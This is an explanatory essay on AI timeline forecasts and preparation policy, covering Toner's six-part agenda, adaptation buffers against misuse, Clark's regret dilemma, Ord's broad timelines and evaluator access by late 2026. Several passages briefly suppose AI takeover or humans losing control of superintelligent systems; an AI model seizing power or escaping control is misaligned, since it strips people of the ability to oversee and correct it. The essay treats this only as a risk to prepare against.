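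The gap between the two rows is much harder to explain. An occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task by 2047, it is unclear why automating every occupation would take another 69 years. Slow adoption can't be the reason, because the survey asked when automation would be feasible. Perhaps people picture a surgeon or a priest when they read "every occupation" and something like a benchmark when they read "every task". Whatever the reason, these researchers did not have a settled date in mind.

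Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. They tend to be earlier when respondents are asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50% than when they are given a year and asked for the chance. In one survey about AI, asking the question differently changed the answer by a factor of 750,000. So 2047 falling just outside Toner's window should not count for much.

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, to which Todd gave some of his forecasts, is newer and avoids part of this problem. The institute repeatedly asks the same experts about things anyone can check later, such as benchmark scores, though these forecasts don't give a date for human-level AI.

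### A doubt about the method is not a date

Skeptics often cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. About 76% of respondents thought scaling current approaches was unlikely to lead to AGI. Fortune took this as a sign that most academics sided with LeCun, and a commenter on Toner's essay said that it "implies longer timelines".

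Doubting that scaling is enough does imply somewhat longer timelines, but it's easy to exaggerate how much longer. Suppose a researcher gives scaling only a 20% chance of being enough. If it is enough, she thinks AGI has a 90% chance of arriving within 20 years. If it isn't, she thinks there is a 40% chance that somebody will find what is missing and build AGI in that time. Her overall chance is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50%. She would side with the 76% in the AAAI survey, and her median would still be 20 years.

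If she gave scaling an 80% chance instead, the total would be 80%. Her doubt lowers the total by 30 percentage points, a large drop, but her median stays within Toner's window. The AAAI result implies a long timeline only if one also assumes that the missing idea will take decades to find. The survey result doesn't include that claim, and LeCun thinks he is already working on the idea.

What counts as "current approaches" also changes over time. A researcher who says that scaling will fail may count each new training technique as the missing idea, while a colleague counts it as more scaling. If a system built with those techniques arrived in 2035, both could conclude that they had been right.

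### Agreeing on the year but not the event

The *Nature* comment that counted existing systems as AGI appeared in February 2026, the same month Ng said "many decades". Ord would set the bar a bit higher but agrees that it is now debatable whether existing systems qualify. Commenters on Toner's essay had made similar claims a year earlier. One dated AGI to 2022 and remarked that people predicting "AGI" now meant systems superhuman at everything.

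| Who | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* comment | Systems that deserve the name AGI | Already here |
| Karpathy | AGI | About 2035 |
| Erdil | AI that can do all remote work | 2045 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that can do every task | 2047 |
| Ng | AI that can do any intellectual task, including learning to drive a truck | Many decades away |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that can do every occupation | 2116 |

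This spread comes partly from disagreement about the technology and partly from different definitions of AGI, and the table doesn't show how much comes from each. *Nature*'s contributors and Ng could agree about everything current models can do and still give dates for AGI that are decades apart.

Changing definitions are a problem for Toner because she compares forecasts made years apart. If businesses have lowered the bar, as Ng says, then timelines have shortened partly because people are now predicting an easier event. Some people have also raised the bar. Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that a "timeline" now typically means the time until some form of superintelligence, and people who give the same date for a harder event expect faster progress than they did before. Nobody has measured which change is larger. The AI Impacts survey is useful here because it used the same questions in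 both rounds, and the predicted dates still became earlier.

Mowshowitz lists other events that people may mean when they give a timeline, including AI taking over AI research, AI having an impact on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. All of these could happen before a machine meets Ng's definition of AGI. An AI that could do nearly all office work and AI research but couldn't learn to drive a truck wouldn't meet it, so we can't tell from Ng's "many decades" when he expects such a system.

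## What preparation does the essay call for, and is it the right response?

Someone who isn't sure what "human-level" means, or when it will arrive, can still ask what would help. Toner's answer, as an AI-generated abstract of the essay lists it, has six parts:

- Measurement means testing what an AI system can do and how reliably. The tests wear out quickly, as FrontierMath did in 2026, so somebody has to keep writing harder ones.
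- Interpretability means working out, from the numbers inside a neural network, why it produces the outputs it does. This is basic research, and nobody can schedule the results.
- Alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals people intend. Two days after the essay, Toner published a post calling the core challenge "steerability". It separates the question of whether anyone can steer a system at all from the question of where to steer it.
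- Independent verification means outside organisations checking what companies claim about their own systems. They need expert staff, access and a reputation, all of which take time to acquire.
- International consensus on safety means governments agreeing on, for instance, which systems are too dangerous to build.
- Technical capacity in government means officials who can read a test result and tell whether to worry. A government has to hire them, and they may need years to reach posts where they can use what they know.

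International agreements are slow partly because it takes time to find practical ways to carry them out. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Ord describes how the United States and the Soviet Union cut their fleets of nuclear bombers. Someone eventually proposed sawing the planes in half on the runway and dragging the halves apart with tractors, so that the other side's spy planes could see the result. Ord complains that many people who call an AI agreement impossible to verify have spent less than a day thinking about it.

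Work with a long lead time is urgent because nobody knows the deadline. Anyone who knew it could count back from it and might find that the work didn't need to start yet. Ord, for example, gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, and his median estimate is 12 years away. On those figures, a five-year project has an 80% chance of finishing in time if it starts now, but only a little over 50% if it starts in five years. Waiting would reduce the project's expected value by about a third, unless people learn enough in the meantime to do it much better.

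### Adaptation buffers

In her list, Toner says little about what to do when a dangerous capability is already here. She took that up on 5 April 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the third post of her newsletter's first week. She accepts that AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, that some people would try, and that society can't yet reliably stop them. But she disagrees with the conclusion that the only remedy is to keep such AI from most people indefinitely. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had recently proposed doing this by tracking advanced chips, securing the files that contain trained models, and building safeguards into the models.

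She objects that although training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, matching any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a good gaming laptop only a couple of years later. (Labenz, in The Cognitive Revolution, gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just cut the cost of advanced reasoning.) A government can therefore monitor the few companies at the frontier, but a given ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, won't stay scarce for long.

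Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but would end up scrutinising anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a similar point using the history of nuclear weapons. Enforcement took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was feasible only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

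Toner proposes preparing for attacks during the "adaptation buffer", the period between the first appearance of a capability in the most advanced models and its spread to almost everyone. During that period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do. Against hacking, they could train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the newest models into defensive software and plan for recovery after a major attack. Against engineered diseases, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. Toner stresses that she isn't an expert in either field and that these examples are only a sketch.

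She suggests two ways to lengthen a buffer. Companies can delay the spread of a capability, as they already do when openly available models trail private ones by months or years. Researchers can spot the capability earlier, for instance by running trials to measure how much a model helps people trying to make a bioweapon. By April 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had concluded from its own tests that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help.

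Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had proposed the general idea about a year earlier, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argued that controlling which systems exist and how they spread gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control also blocks good uses along with bad ones. They wanted more work on reducing the harm a capability does at a given level of spread.

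A buffer starts when a particular capability appears, so using it doesn't require a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. That is useful when forecasters disagree by decades. But progress that brings human-level AI sooner would probably shorten the buffers too. If several new threats, economic disruption and the possibility of losing control of superintelligent systems all arrived within a few years, Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". She also limits the proposal to misuse by people. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would work for machines more capable than their makers, because societies have long experience with people misusing new tools but none with such machines.

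### Clark's dilemma

A week before Toner's essay, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worried in his newsletter that measures like these might not be enough. In *What if the timelines are correct?*, Clark (2025) wrote that he had so far backed only "no regret" policies, which would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030 or 2040. He listed outside testing of AI systems, government monitoring of AI's effect on the economy, investment in chips and electricity, and better security at the leading developers.

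But Clark himself expected powerful AI within the presidential term, and he feared that people who expected it at the end of 2026 or in 2027 might be right. In that case, he thought, these policies would almost certainly be insufficient. The stronger measures he considered would all be costly mistakes if AI took longer:

| Measure | Benefit if AI comes soon | Cost if it comes late |
|---|---|---|
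| Extreme security at AI companies | Fewer hacks and insider threats | Slower progress, miserable staff and a later swing back to laxity |
| Compulsory testing by outsiders before release | A check on imminent risks | Friction and a backlash, as with California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 |
| Loud warnings about specific misuses | Policymakers pay attention | People stop listening, and somebody may copy the misuse |

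Almost everything on Toner's list is a "no regret" measure. That makes it easy for her audience of people with long timelines to accept, since few would regret governments hiring some technical staff even if advanced AI didn't arrive until 2045. But a programme that is so easy for them to accept probably isn't enough if advanced AI arrives in 2027, and by late 2026 several well-known forecasters were giving dates close to that.

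Ord replies to Clark in his interview without naming him. He thinks it is a mistake to choose the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does the most good. Suppose a measure costs 1 and prevents harm worth 20, but only if transformative AI arrives within three years, which Ord gives about a 10% chance. The expected benefit is 2, twice the cost, even though its supporters will look foolish nine times out of ten.

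But looking foolish can do real harm. In his essay for Forethought, Ord himself warns that people working on AI risk could lose influence if years pass without the upheaval they talked about. That danger is greatest for Clark's loud warnings and smaller for security, which a company can strengthen without making public predictions.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published on the economics blog Noahpinion, tries to avoid the dilemma by accepting only measures that cost little or clearly help even if AI never automates AI research. The measures must also not handicap the more careful companies and countries, or create a regulator that is easy to misuse. The recommendations overlap with much of Toner's list, including government capacity and verification, and add technology for resilience.

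The leader of PauseAI US, a campaign group, goes to the other extreme. In *Enough about AI timelines* she argues that pausing frontier development until it is safe to proceed makes sense on nearly any timeline, and that a plan which depends on every forecast update is "too finicky" to bother with. A pause may well have benefits on nearly any timeline, but its downsides grow as timelines lengthen. A pause that starts 15 years before the danger gives up 15 years of whatever good the newer systems would have done, and its supporters would have to keep it in place all that time.

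### Ord's broad timelines

Ord calls Toner's essay "great", but in an essay for Forethought published on 18 March 2026, he argues that planners should have "broad timelines", spreading their probability over many years rather than committing to short or long ones. A narrow forecast implies that equally well-informed peers hardly ever see things more clearly than the forecaster, when they do about half the time. Many well-known forecasters also have broad distributions.

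Ord's best example is Kokotajlo, who has a reputation for very short timelines. Ord uses his forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's single most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. He assigns 28% to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. Ord thinks an official who understood this would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when such AI will arrive, and that this would be a better summary than "four years".

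Ord's distribution for transformative AI has a similar shape to Kokotajlo's but is more spread out, with an 80% interval that stretches to 100 years. In the July interview, his median was still 2038, though he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. Kokotajlo's forecasts moved earlier during 2026, but the reasoning still holds. A planner with either distribution has to take both early and late arrival seriously.

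Ord recommends hedging against the chance that advanced AI arrives in the next few years. He would put more effort into preparing for this than its probability alone would justify, because it is the case the world is least prepared for. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do far too little of this hedging. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk do plenty, and may even be betting on short timelines.

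In case transformative AI arrives late, Ord recommends work that takes years to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department. He once thought it was too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have much effect. He now thinks the 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI arriving first reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time.

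If transformative AI arrives in 2035, new companies may lead the field by then, and American export controls may have pushed China to build a strong chip industry of its own. Plans that depend on today's officeholders or companies would lose much of their value. Toner's six items would remain fairly useful, because a government with good technical staff can use them whichever company is ahead.

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recommends a portfolio in which people who can achieve something now keep at it and others spend a decade building institutions. He doesn't want every person to hedge in every direction, but he thinks it is a mistake to treat one date as certain and have everyone make the same bet.

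One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post of Forethought's essay doubted that people working on AI risk are hedging well. The commenter thought they put too much effort into alignment and too little into slowing AI down, and had seen almost no research on how to solve AI's other problems if timelines are short. This is also a fair challenge to Toner's list, because half of it is research, which can finish too late.

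### Where effort counts most

Even if AI is equally likely to arrive on either of two dates, a year of work may do more good if it arrives on one than on the other. People in this debate call this difference leverage. In a LessWrong reply to Forethought's essay, a commenter (Ryan Greenblatt, according to another commenter) argues that most people should focus on short timelines because leverage is higher there. The commenter reasons that fewer people are working on the problem now, the risk is greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's. The commenter adds that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes soon.

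Greenblatt also thinks early dates are fairly likely. He gives a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Someone with Ord's distribution could accept every claim about leverage and still put more effort into slow projects.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from January 2026, had already disputed part of this argument. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It says the benefit of preventing an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without one. People who argue for prioritizing short timelines usually consider only the reduction in risk.

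To estimate how good the future would be, two people separately guessed the chances of avoiding four other ways it could go badly. The first person's guesses were:

| Assuming no AI takeover and success in the rows above | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group seizes nearly all power | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Enough people with good values have influence | 57% | 65% | 55% |
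| Society reflects and bargains well enough | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% |

The note gives 14% for the last figure, but its numbers multiply to 16%. The first person's 2035 figure is about 30% higher than the 2027 figure. The second person was much more pessimistic, with totals of 4.4%, 6.8% and 4.3%, but also put 2035 highest, about 50% above 2027. By these estimates, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world does as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

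These numbers are very uncertain. The two people who made them call several of them "illegible guesses" and say that repeating the exercise on another day could easily have put 2027 first. The note is more useful for its advice about who should work on what. According to the note, it is plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should focus on short timelines. Funders should focus on dates nearer to 2035, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars right away. The effective altruism community has also historically grown by 10–25% a year, according to the note, and eight more years at that rate would make it two to six times larger. The note advises people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover to plan tentatively for dates around 2045.

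Greenblatt and Forethought therefore disagree less than they appear to. His advice is mainly about how skilled people should use their time, and on that question Forethought's note also leans towards short timelines. Of the objections to his view, he is most sympathetic to the argument about improving the future in other ways, though he doesn't currently accept it. On either view, alignment researchers should work as if time is short, while a foundation that wants to build up verification bodies can reasonably plan for the mid-2030s.

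### What existed by December 2026

Twenty months after the essay, independent verification had probably advanced most. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access much like its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

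This is much more access than outsiders had in early 2025, and it took far less than a decade to arrange. But the companies agreed to it voluntarily and keep some control over what the public sees. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's November report. METR is on both companies' lists, which suggests that few organisations can do this work.

There was almost no international consensus to begin with. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, Toner described the United States and China as barely talking, and she complained that American policymakers had never agreed on what their chip export controls were for. In September 2026, after a summit, the US announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November Donald Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need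 for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The American treasury secretary said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. The governments now have a way to talk but have published no agreement on which systems are too dangerous to build.

Adaptation buffers have been tried in cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at hacking, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software first. About two months later the company released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The head start helped people find flaws faster than they could fix them. In November *Infosecurity Magazine* covered a critical review of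 Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. In the review's count, 217 flaws were marked as fixed and another 4,866 had been reported to the software's maintainers.
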